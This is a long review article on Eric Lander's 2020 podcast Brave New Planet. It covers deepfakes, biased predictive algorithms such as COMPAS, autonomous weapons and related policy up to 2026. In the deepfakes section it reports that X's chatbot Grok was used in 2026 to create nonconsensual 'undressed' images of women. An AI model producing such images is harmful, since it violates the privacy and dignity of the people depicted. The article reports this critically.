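# Brave New Planet, Eric Lander's 2020 podcast on deepfakes, autonomous weapons, algorithms and other powerful technologies

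## Who made the series and how an episode works

*Brave New Planet* is a podcast about powerful new technologies and the choices the public must make about them. The geneticist Eric Lander hosted its seven episodes, which came out between 12 October and 23 November 2020, after a trailer on 28 September. The series was a joint production of the podcast company Pushkin Industries, *The Boston Globe* and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre tied to MIT and Harvard.

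The series has five long episodes, each on one technology, with one shorter conversation before them and another after. Deepfakes are images, video or sound made with machine learning that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. A lethal autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. A predictive algorithm is a program that uses data to estimate an unknown fact or future outcome, such as a person's risk of rearrest. A gene drive is a genetic element inherited by more than the usual half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population.

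### The host and the partners

Lander earned a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford before moving into biology. He became one of the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, and then the founding director of the Broad Institute. *The Next Administration Must Get Science and Technology Policy Right* (Lander, 2020), an opinion piece published six days before the trailer, also lists him as a professor at MIT and Harvard Medical School and a former co-chair of President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He advised the Obama White House for all eight years.

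Lander knew some of the guests through that career. He had known Ash Carter, the former Secretary of Defense, since both were young scientists at Oxford. He sat on a civilian advisory board for the Defense Department with the engineer Missy Cummings, and on a working group about artificial intelligence at the National Institutes of Health with the researcher Kate Crawford. He tells listeners about each of these connections. A fair number of the guests came from the circle that advises politicians on science, although Lander repeats that the decisions "aren't just up to scientists or politicians."

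The series came out in autumn 2020 because the pandemic delayed it. In Brave New Planet's last episode, *What Will It Take?* (2020), Lander explains that planning began more than a year earlier and that the team meant to finish and release everything in spring 2020. The finished episodes probably still reflect the original plan, since Lander travels to North Carolina and New York to meet people in person but advises listeners to gather online for the time being. The delay also meant that episodes came out both before and after the presidential election, and the finale opens with the networks calling the result for Joe Biden.

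The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, paid for part of the series. It lists a grant to the Broad Institute, which also provided the host, for a podcast on the "social, economic, and health implications" of advances in science and technology.

Pushkin contributed its podcast business. Malcolm Gladwell, the guest in the first episode, is one of the company's founders. Pushkin could also advertise the series on its other shows, and Deep Background (2020) carried the whole deepfakes episode two days after its release. Pushkin later used the series' feed to promote its other programmes, until at least October 2023. In one listing of the feed, only eight of the twenty entries, counting the trailer, belong to the series.

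The *Globe*'s part fell to its Opinion team, with whom Lander developed the series. He announced it on 8 October in The Boston Globe's *Just when we need it most, science is in danger* (2020), a plea for repairing trust between scientists and the public. Companion pieces on at least three of the technologies appeared that autumn:

- On geoengineering, The Boston Globe's *Some wonder if we could geoengineer our way out of climate crisis* (2020) carried a conditional verdict: the technology could do more good than harm only in a world already cutting its emissions hard.
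- On gene drives, Esvelt (2020), in *The ethical way to alter organisms*, wrote as one of the scientists who had first described, in 2014, how to build them with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
- On weapons, a defence of autonomy ran in The Boston Globe's *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, which the laboratory of Ronald Arkin, a guest in that episode, keeps on its website. Mary Wareham, another guest, put the opposite case in a piece that Human Rights Watch (2020) dated 26 October, the day the episode came out.

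The series' website offered the materials behind each episode, suggestions for further study and biographies of the guests. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Brave New Planet* (2020) listed the podcast as a non-credit resource in the university's free catalogue of teaching materials. Chipman's learner's guide, also titled *Brave New Planet*, matched the episodes with free MIT courses, pairing geoengineering, for instance, with lecture notes on atmospheric chemistry.

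### The seven episodes

The release dates below follow the Brave New Planet feed. Several of the questions come from the trailer, in which Eric Lander asks them in succession.

| No. | Title | Released (2020) | Question and guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What's at Stake | 12 October | How is the place of science in society changing? With the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. |
| 2 | Deepfakes and the Future of Truth | 12 October | Can truth and democracy survive deepfakes? Guests include Francesca Panetta of MIT's Center for Advanced Virtuality. |
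| 3 | A Radical Approach to Climate Change | 19 October | Should people alter the Earth's atmosphere to hold off climate change? |
| 4 | Killer Robots and the Future of War | 26 October | Should anyone ever allow lethal autonomous weapons? With Sebastian Thrun, Missy Cummings, Ash Carter, Paul Scharre, Ronald Arkin and Mary Wareham. |
| 5 | What Algorithms Say About You | 2 November | When should predictive algorithms make big decisions about people? Guests include Greg Corrado, Lily Peng, Kate Crawford, Christine Vogeli, Julia Angwin and Martha Minow. |
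| 6 | Reshaping Nature Through Gene Drives | 9 November | Should people release a new genetic technology into the wild? |
| 7 | What Will It Take? | 23 November | How can a society find common goals and argue productively about solutions? With the journalist Niala Boodhoo. |

The first and last episodes are conversations between Lander and a single journalist. The last one runs 28 minutes, less than half the length of the weapons or algorithms episode. Lander opens it with a short scripted introduction and a "big question", as he does elsewhere, but it has no numbered chapters or panel of experts. Boodhoo, who then hosted the daily news podcast *Axios Today*, asks Lander as many questions as he asks her, so he has to defend his own views, whereas in the five technology episodes he mostly asks questions and narrates.

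Those five episodes last about an hour each. *A Radical Approach to Climate Change* (2020) lasts 58 minutes, and the algorithms episode lasts 70.

### How a long episode runs

All five episodes follow much the same plan, and the one on weapons, Brave New Planet's *Killer Robots and the Future of War* (2020), is a good example. It begins with the standard opening line ("Utopia or dystopia. It's up to us."), followed by a story.

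The story is set on the night of 26 September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier, and Lander plays part of Ronald Reagan's televised response to convey the tension of the time. An alarm sounded in a command centre outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the 44-year-old duty officer, had orders to report any attack, but it puzzled him that the Americans would start a war with only five of their missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he admitted to the BBC thirty years later that he had not been sure. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds over North Dakota.

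Petrov comes up again later in the episode, in a discussion of wars that algorithms might escalate by accident and in the conclusion, as an example of a human who can overrule a machine. His story is wonderful but somewhat weaker as evidence. The Soviet computer could raise an alarm but could not fire anything, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do with his report. It is also a single case, memorable because Petrov judged correctly. Lander includes examples of human error too. Cummings, one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, describes colleagues who killed civilians, or their own troops, because they received too much information too fast.

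Lander draws "today's big question" from the story. In the weapons episode, he asks whether anyone should ever allow autonomous weapons, if so when, and if not, whether anyone can stop them. He then gives a short speech that recurs almost word for word in the algorithms episode. He introduces himself, says that new technologies are arriving fast, with large benefits and risks, and calls his listeners "stewards", meaning people jointly responsible for how technology is used. A few clips from the interviews follow as a preview.

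The body of the weapons episode has ten numbered chapters, and the first five present the case for the technology. They start with Thrun, the computer scientist whose team built Stanley, a driverless Volkswagen that won a desert race staged by the Pentagon's research agency in 2005. Lander then moves to the Tomahawk cruise missile, robots that might one day enter a building ahead of the infantry, and an Israeli drone that already picks its own targets. Chapter five features Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who hopes that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

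Lander then turns to the risks, asking "What could possibly go wrong?", which is also the title of chapter six. That chapter covers malfunctions, the next covers terrorists who get hold of the technology, and chapter eight covers the worry that people feel less responsible for killing when a machine chooses the victim.

The turn can come before the middle of an episode. In Brave New Planet's *What Algorithms Say About You* (2020), Lander asks the same question in the same words at the start of chapter three, after explanation and good news. That episode also opens cheerfully, with the Babel fish, the creature in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. The plan ensures that both sides are heard, but Lander and his producers decide how much time each gets.

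The last two chapters on weapons cover remedies. Wareham, who coordinates a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argues for a treaty banning the weapons. Lander then reports that Arkin, Cummings, Carter and Scharre, a former Pentagon official, all oppose a complete ban, each for a different reason and with a different alternative. He does not take a side, but he does challenge his guests. When Carter calls a treaty too easy to fake, Lander asks what harm it would do for the United States to sign anyway. Lander interviews the guests separately and sets their arguments side by side in his narration, so Wareham never gets to answer the four people who disagree with her.

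The conclusion is titled "Choose your planet". Lander briefly reviews the hopes and dangers, then poses the options as open questions (a full ban, a limited one, a national one, or none because nations would never trust each other's promises). He takes a position only on timing, saying the moment to decide is "probably now". He then suggests everyday things listeners can do. They can invite friends to dinner to debate the matter, online until it is safe to meet, or organise a discussion for a book club, a faith group or a campus. He also suggests talking to people who have served in the military or fled a war, and emailing elected representatives to ask what they think. The episode ends with a joke about a car so autonomous that it refuses to drive its owner to work because it has fallen in love with a motorcycle.

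### Cats, dogs and machine learning

In the weapons episode, Lander mentions only in passing that modern artificial intelligence gets its instructions from "training data". A week later, in the algorithms episode, he has Greg Corrado, a Google Research scientist who helped found the company's Google Brain unit in 2011, explain what that means. Corrado uses the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. Programmers used to write rules about the length of the whiskers, the kind of fur and the presence of stripes, which worked to some extent but made many mistakes. In machine learning, they instead build a network of very simple decision-making units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, and connect them more or less at random. They show the network a picture and it produces a guess. When the guess is wrong, they adjust the connections slightly to make the right answer more likely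 next time, and they repeat this over a great many pictures until errors become rare. The idea is decades old, but by Corrado's account computers became fast enough, and collections of examples large enough, for it to beat handwritten rules only around 2010. Even the builders may not understand how the finished program reaches an answer, because it is a mass of adjusted connections. The method also depends heavily on the examples. If every dog in the training pictures is a border collie and every cat a tabby, Corrado points out, nobody can be sure how the program will classify a chihuahua.

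## The episodes on deepfakes and on algorithms that judge people

Brave New Planet's *Deepfakes and the Future of Truth* (2020) opens with a fake broadcast about the Apollo 11 mission. In the transcript that Deep Background published with its rerun, Apollo 11 lifts off, alarms sound during the descent to the Moon, and a deepfake of President Nixon tells the nation that the astronauts will not come home. Alarms did sound during the real descent in 1969, but they were harmless. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire wrote the speech in case the landing failed, and Nixon never delivered it.

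### How MIT made the fake Nixon

Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund directed the film, according to the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality's *About the Project*, and it premiered at a documentary festival in Amsterdam in November 2019. Most of the work went into the voice. The directors gathered two to three hours of recordings of Nixon speaking, mainly about Vietnam, and cut them into clips of one to three seconds. An actor, Lewis D. Wheeler, listened to each clip and repeated it. The company Respeecher used thousands of these pairs to build a model that converted Wheeler's voice into Nixon's, and Wheeler then performed Safire's speech.

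The visuals took only a couple of days and some phone footage of Wheeler. According to MIT News, a second company, Canny AI, studied and replicated the movement of Nixon's mouth and lips. It used film of his resignation speech, which the directors chose because he looked so sombre, and changed only the area around the mouth, so every blink and gesture is Nixon's own.

Lander explains the method with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a recording or picture into a much shorter code, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original from that code. To fake a voice, engineers train one decoder, N, on Nixon's clips and another, A, on the actor's, using a single encoder, E, for both. After training, N(E(x)) is close to x for any clip x of Nixon, and A(E(y)) is close to y for any clip y of the actor. Because both men's clips go through the same encoder,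 it tends to keep what their speech has in common, such as the words and their timing, and leave the sound of each voice to that man's decoder. The engineers then encode a clip y of the actor and run the code through Nixon's decoder, so that N(E(y)) is the actor's sentence in Nixon's voice.

That explains the general technique well, but perhaps simplifies what Respeecher did. A shared encoder does not need the two speakers to say the same things, so Wheeler's repetition suggests that the company's model also learned from matched pairs.

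Lander then discusses generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which date from 2014. One program, the generator, makes fake photographs, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each adjusts to the other until the fakes are very hard to spot. Lander mistakenly says that GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, also uses GANs, but it has no discriminator. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that OpenAI trained a neural network on more than eight million documents to predict the next words of a text.

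### Fakes that need not fool anyone

Lander says that 96 percent of fake videos online are non-consensual pornography. The figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), in which Ajder, Patrini and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos in the summer of 2019, 14,056 of them pornographic. They found the pornographic sites by searching for phrases such as "deepfake porn website", and most of the other videos on YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes. They would probably have missed a fake that its maker passed off as real. They also largely skipped the dark web and the internet outside the English-speaking world, as IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* points out. The figure is sound for openly labelled deepfakes, but it does not cover every kind of fake video.

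Noelle Martin, a law graduate from Perth in Australia, was eighteen when she ran an image search on a photograph of herself and found her face on pornographic pictures. Police, government agencies and a private investigator could do nothing, since the sites and probably the culprits were overseas. In 2018, after she had begun campaigning, someone emailed her a link to a fake video tagged with her name and the word "feminist". She believes its maker wanted to silence her. She says it didn't look real, but people blamed and shamed her anyway and it limited her career, so better detection would not have helped her much. She petitioned politicians and worked on law reform in Western Australia and New South Wales, and Australia now bans sharing intimate images without consent, including altered ones.

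Of the fears in the episode, this one has come true most fully. In 2019 a program called DeepNude, which "undressed" photographs of women, drew so many visitors that its website crashed. Its creators withdrew it, but within weeks Ajder and colleagues found repackaged copies and paid imitations. By January 2026 users of X were replying to women's posts and asking its chatbot, Grok, to do much the same to their pictures. On Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), the Berkeley forensics expert Hany Farid, one of Lander's guests, said that a forger now needs only one photograph. Most of the services in the 2019 count needed around 250. Farid added that many of the same requests fail in ChatGPT and Gemini, so X could have prevented the abuse.

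The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. Farid complains that victims still have to search the internet for their own pictures. The European Union added a ban on nudification apps to its AI Act, and the European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It is too early to tell how well either law works.

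### Doubt, detection and life logs

Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, and Bobby Chesney wrote two early articles on deepfakes that the Federalist Society credits with introducing the subject to lawyers and security experts. In the episode, Citron describes the "liar's dividend", which means that the more people know about deepfakes, the more easily a wrongdoer can dismiss a genuine recording. Her example is Trump, who apologised in 2016 for his remarks on the *Access Hollywood* tape and suggested a year later that the voice was not his.

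Ajder and colleagues describe two cases. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of him, which critics called a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video's oddness. In Malaysia, a minister and his supporters dismissed as fake a sex tape that allegedly showed him. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video, though that does not prove the Malaysian tape genuine. In Gabon, the doubt hurt a government that may have been telling the truth, so liars are not the only people who benefit from such doubt.

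Farid's own remedy is detection. He checks, for instance, whether the reflections in a person's eyes match the lighting of the scene, and he keeps some of his couple of dozen techniques secret so that forgers can't prepare for them. But he tells Lander, "I'm going to lose this war." Making a fake is easier than exposing one, forgers can train a generator against any detector they know of, and users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. He hoped detection would work somewhat as it does with counterfeit money, where experts quickly catch anyone using an off-the-shelf tool and only skilled forgers get through. By 2026, he told Science Friday, people in his laboratory's experiments could do no better than chance at telling fake photographs from real ones, and only slightly better than chance with video. Those experiments test people and not forensic software, so they don't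 quite settle his forecast, though hardly anyone scrolling through a feed has such software.

An app can also prove that a video is real by signing it cryptographically as it is recorded and putting the signature on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is practically impossible to alter. That would suit a politician's public events. Citron worries that a company might go further and keep "immutable life logs" of its chief executive, recording everything the person says and does, to disprove a faked video of a bribe the night before a share offering. Insurers had already contacted her about the idea. Health plans give discounts to people who wear fitness trackers, and she expects similar incentives to reduce everyone's privacy. Her objection seems right for private life, but it is not a reason to avoid signing videos of press conferences.

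### Fines, brakes and elections

Citron also thinks an outright ban on deepfakes would violate the First Amendment and block good uses too, so Lander turns to the platforms. American law mostly shields them from liability for what their users post.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, would fine platforms for failure and let them work out the method. For example, he proposes a fine of $10,000 per view for videos of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch. Five views would cost $50,000 and a million views $10 billion, so a platform would make very sure that no such video spread widely. This is persuasive for footage of a massacre, which is easy to recognise. With political fakes, a platform facing such fines would surely delete satire and disputed clips to be safe. Facebook had already sorted political fakes badly with a simple rule. Under a policy against misleading AI video, it removed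 the educational Nixon film but left up a clip of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk, because nobody had used AI to make it.

Joan Donovan, who studied media manipulation at Harvard, suggests that platforms review a post before it reaches the trending list, much as stock exchanges slow trading when a price moves too fast. She would also tie the number of staff to the number of users. The review would delay some true news, but it is probably the most workable idea in the episode because nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as false.

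The fears about elections have only partly come true. In January 2024 a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. But nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election, and there has been nothing like Farid's nightmare of a fake Trump announcing a nuclear strike on Iran. Lander wondered whether California and Texas laws against deepfakes of candidates would survive in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a later, broader California law on First Amendment grounds.

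Another worry in the episode is fake public opinion, but its figures are wrong. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Listeners hear that 96 percent of the 22 million comments were fake and that the fakes favoured repeal. Weiss gives the same percentage for comments that looked like products of search-and-replace, which may include form letters signed by real people. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the state's attorney general later put the number of fakes at nearly 18 million, or about 82 percent. A group funded by the broadband industry had paid for 8.5 million of them. But a 19-year-old in California had sent 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and an unknown source had sent another 1.6 million on that side. Slightly more than half of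 the fakes therefore opposed repeal.

The worry was reasonable. In October 2019 Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up 55 percent of the comments submitted, and Weiss later withdrew them. In a follow-up survey, 108 people trying to tell human comments from machine-written ones were right 49.6 percent of the time, about as well as guessing.

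Something similar may have happened in Southern California in 2025. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes more than 20,000 emails opposing fees on gas heaters, sent through a company that advertises its AI tools. Officials wrote to a few of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. The board rejected the plan seven to five. It is unclear what the AI did, and the emails may not have been decisive, because a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue.

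### A score that measured spending

The algorithms episode, released three weeks later, is better supported, because two of its guests had found the numbers themselves. It starts with a success by Lily Peng's team at Google, which trained a program on 130,000 photographs of retinas with 880,000 diagnoses from eye doctors. The first version matched American specialists at spotting diabetic eye disease. Peng's program learned from answers to the question she was asking, but Christine Vogeli found out what happens when the answers are to a slightly different question.

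Vogeli's employer, a Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, gives its most complex patients a care manager who coordinates their treatment. It relied partly on a risk score from an insurer's algorithm to find the top three percent. Her team noticed that doctors were recommending rather different patients than the algorithm did. Black patients the algorithm picked had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

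The algorithm used no information about race, and it predicted patients' costs well. But Black patients used less care than equally ill white patients, so they cost less and scored lower. Vogeli thinks the reasons they used less care include lower trust in the health system and jobs that leave no time for appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, the study published in *Science* in 2019 and listed among the episode's sources, calculates that correcting the fault would raise Black patients' share of the high-risk group from 18 to 47 percent. The hospitals changed to a score based on illness alone, which Vogeli's team was still testing when she spoke to Lander.

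### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

The journalist Julia Angwin had a harder job, because the company Equivant would not reveal how its algorithm, COMPAS, worked. COMPAS scores criminal defendants from one to ten on their risk of offending again, and some judges consult the score when they set bail or sentences. Angwin's team at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get 18,000 scores from Broward County in Florida, then checked who had been rearrested within two years. Black defendants who had not been rearrested were twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk score, and white defendants who had been rearrested were twice as likely as their Black counterparts to have a low-risk score. ProPublica published the findings in May 2016 as *Machine Bias*.

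Some statisticians replied that the same data showed COMPAS was not biased, since Black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest. A hypothetical example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose police later rearrest 50 percent of one group of 1,000 people and 30 percent of another. In both groups, the algorithm flags 70 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 70 percent of the people it flags are rearrested.

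| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 150 | 90 |
| Not rearrested in all | 500 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 90 of 700, or 13% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get one in the first group. The reason is simple algebra. Let p be a group's rearrest rate, v the share of flags that prove correct and s the share of rearrested people whom the algorithm flagged. Then:

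false-alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If v and s are equal across the groups, only the last factor differs. It is 1 in the first group and 3/7 in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved results of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), as did Chouldechova in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Lander says the problem is unavoidable unless the two groups have identical arrest rates. He leaves out perfect prediction. If v and s are both 1, nobody in either group suffers a false alarm. This exception is of little practical use to a court, because no one can predict crime perfectly.

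Better mathematics won't settle which kind of fairness to choose. A judge wants a score to indicate the same risk for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being jailed by mistake. A court could equalize the rate of false alarms across racial groups by setting a stricter cut-off for one group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

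The rearrest figures may be the bigger problem, because COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes. Lander points out that police arrest Black people more often than white people for offences, such as illegal drug use, that both groups commit at similar rates. Vogeli could replace cost with illness because hospitals keep records of illness, but courts have no record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

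Defenders of the scores say that judges are biased too. Angwin agrees that many are, but sees no reason to build a bias into every decision. Martha Minow, a former dean of Harvard Law School, wants defendants to have access to the code of any algorithm that influences a court's decision about them. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his high COMPAS score, had no right to know how the score worked. The court reasoned that the score was only one factor and that he could still dispute its accuracy. Angwin objects that nobody can argue that a seven should be a four without knowing how the seven was calculated.

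### HireVue and the auditors

Lindsey Zuloaga, a physicist by training, was director of data science at HireVue, whose software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews. The software compared their words, tone, pauses and facial expressions with those of past applicants who had done well in the job. Zuloaga's team checked the scores for differences by age, race and gender, and removed the features that caused them. Lander asked whether outsiders should certify those checks. She leaned towards no, partly because the company had many models and changed them constantly. A few months later she wrote to say that she had changed her mind, because people assume the worst about a company that shares nothing. She later reported that an outside audit had begun. She is the only guest in the two episodes who visibly changes position, and Lander's question seems to have prompted the change.

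HireVue published the results of the audit in January 2021, when it also announced that it had dropped facial analysis. The auditor, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, reported no serious bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the firm had looked at only one use of the software, for early-career applicants, and had relied on documents and interviews without testing the models independently. He thought HireVue's publicity claimed far more than the audit supported.

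Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer, told Lander that cities should audit an algorithm before buying it and again while it is in use. She estimated that New York City had more than thirty, none of them open to inspection. Since 2023 the city has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for software used in hiring and in courts, but legislators have postponed them until December 2027. American courts have changed less. The Loomis ruling still stands in Wisconsin, though since 2019 Idaho has barred the makers of pretrial risk tools from claiming trade secrecy. Congress has not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Lander mentions. The version he describes would have let companies keep their audit results private.

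## The episodes on autonomous weapons, gene drives and solar geoengineering

A city or a court can set rules for the algorithms it uses on its own residents. Autonomous weapons, gene drives and solar geoengineering are harder to govern, because a drone, a mosquito or a cloud of particles can cross a border and affect people who had no say in its release. Some of the effects would also be hard to reverse. All three episodes therefore discuss who may permit the use of these technologies.

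### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre sorts weapons into three classes. With a semi-autonomous weapon, software may help find targets, but a person decides which ones to attack. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and fires at targets by itself while a person watches and could step in, at least in theory. Ships and bases use these against incoming missiles. A fully autonomous weapon has no human supervision after launch.

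Scharre's clearest example of full autonomy in Brave New Planet is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can circle over a wide area for about two and a half hours, looking for enemy radars. When it finds one, it attacks. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Turkey, India, China and South Korea have bought it. Fully autonomous weapons therefore existed well before 2020, although the Harpy targets equipment, not people.

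### Could machines spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin opposes all killing, but he argues for autonomy in weapons because people behave so badly in war. Lander recalls the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed an estimated 504 unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Robots don't panic or take revenge. Arkin expects them to make mistakes, but far fewer than humans in certain narrow situations. He calls his approach "bounded morality". For example, engineers could mark schools, hospitals and mosques on a map and use GPS to stop a weapon from firing at them.

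Missy Cummings adds the example of a child who walks out of a building half a second before a guided missile arrives. People take about half a second to react, so the child dies. A weapon with good enough sensors could steer itself somewhere safe to explode.

Neither example requires a machine to choose whom to kill. Arkin's map would work just as well on a weapon that a soldier fires, and he describes it as a way to "prevent someone from pulling a trigger." Cummings's missile only has to be able to call off an attack. My Lai is also an awkward example because some soldiers there refused to shoot and an American helicopter crew landed to protect villagers, while a robot under the same officers would probably have obeyed orders to shoot.

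Scharre fears a "flash war", in which the algorithms of two armies react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. Something similar happened in financial markets in May 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points in thirteen minutes. An exchange can pause trading, but there is no comparable way to halt two armies.

Cummings worries about responsibility. In a 2004 paper, she described a "moral buffer", in which technology that distances people from killing also makes them feel less responsible for it. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, she expects its users to blame the weapon. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons might reduce post-traumatic stress, but he asks whether armies would kill more if nobody felt troubled by it.

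Scharre also tells a story from his time as an Army Ranger. His sniper team was hiding on the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came to look at them and reported to Taliban fighters by radio. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, so Scharre says that shooting her would have been legal. None of the soldiers suggested it. He argues that a robot that complied perfectly with the laws of war would have shot her. That doesn't follow, because the law may permit soldiers to shoot an enemy scout but doesn't oblige them to, so a robot that held its fire would also have complied. The story does show that legality is too low a standard, and that programmers would have to foresee the cases that call for mercy.

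The argument from human dignity holds that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, just as torture is wrong even when it saves lives. Arkin would not answer this argument even if he proved that robots kill fewer civilians. But the argument has much less force against a weapon that attacks only radars.

### A treaty and its four opponents

Mary Wareham's coalition had 112 member organisations in about 56 countries when she spoke to Lander. It argues that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or recognise a surrender, and that only a human can judge whether civilian deaths are out of proportion to the military gain. Diplomats had failed for six years to define autonomy, so Wareham preferred to ask for "meaningful human control", which includes the ability to intervene and cancel an attack.

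Her model is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which 164 countries had joined, though not the United States, China or Russia. She argues that the stigma influenced even countries that stayed out, and cites the Obama administration's promise to use such mines only in Korea. President Trump cancelled that promise in January 2020, nine months before the episode. More recently, as ThePrint notes, European countries have withdrawn from the treaty because of Russian threats, so stigma seems to restrain countries best when they don't feel in danger.

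Arkin opposes a full ban because he thinks the technology could protect civilians, and he would develop it for that purpose. Scharre thinks a full ban is impractical and would prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers can avoid being targeted as part of a tank crew by leaving the tank, or as riflemen by putting down their rifles, but they have no similar way to avoid a weapon that targets people. He also suspects that armies have less need for these weapons than for other autonomous weapons, so they would worry less about rivals breaking the ban.

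Cummings says that governments can't ban computer code. She wants them to certify that each weapon performs at least as well as a human before it is used. She admits that nobody knows how to do this, even for driverless cars, whose software can behave differently when the angle of the sun changes. Until someone finds a method, her proposal would amount to a moratorium if governments enforced it strictly, and would otherwise have little effect.

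Ash Carter objected that countries would sign a treaty and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large germ-weapons programme anyway. He argued that a treaty would therefore give people a false sense of safety. This is a good argument for inspections, but it would also count against the biological convention, which the United States has stayed in despite the cheating. Carter preferred a national policy and believed the United States already had one.

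Of the four alternatives, Scharre's narrower ban is the most convincing. It covers the weapons to which the dignity argument applies and lets navies keep their missile defences. Its weak point is his suspicion that the weapons it would ban have little military value, which is harder to believe now that small drones are used to hunt individual soldiers every day in Ukraine.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

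Lander tells listeners that Directive 3000.09, which Carter says he wrote in 2012, "currently prevents US forces from deploying fully autonomous lethal weapons," and Carter calls it a national ban. Neither description fits the text. The version in force when the episode came out (Department of Defense, 2012, amended slightly in 2017) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to launch a weapon like the Harpy could arguably meet that standard.

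The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase and sets out an approval procedure, which makes it closer to a licensing scheme than a ban. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they target equipment.

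An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change," and it did not weaken any earlier prohibition. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, analysed the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive helps the United States keep developing autonomous weapons and does not define "appropriate". Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it binds only the Defense Department, not the police or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

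The Pentagon has since moved further towards autonomy. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced what would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later, the project's leaders issued deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan argued that the definitions need updating because no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

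### Use in war and the talks in Geneva

A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed someone on its own. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, so both sides have fitted drones with software that follows a target on the final approach, after the pilot has picked it. In Scharre's terms, those drones are semi-autonomous.

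When Carter explained that he would protect a football stadium by jamming or taking over a drone's radio link, Lander asked about drones that need no link. Carter suggested disguising the target, such as by stuffing ping-pong balls in one's cheeks to fool facial recognition. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, according to activists, armies had by November 2026 used drones capable of independent strikes in a few places, but not widely.

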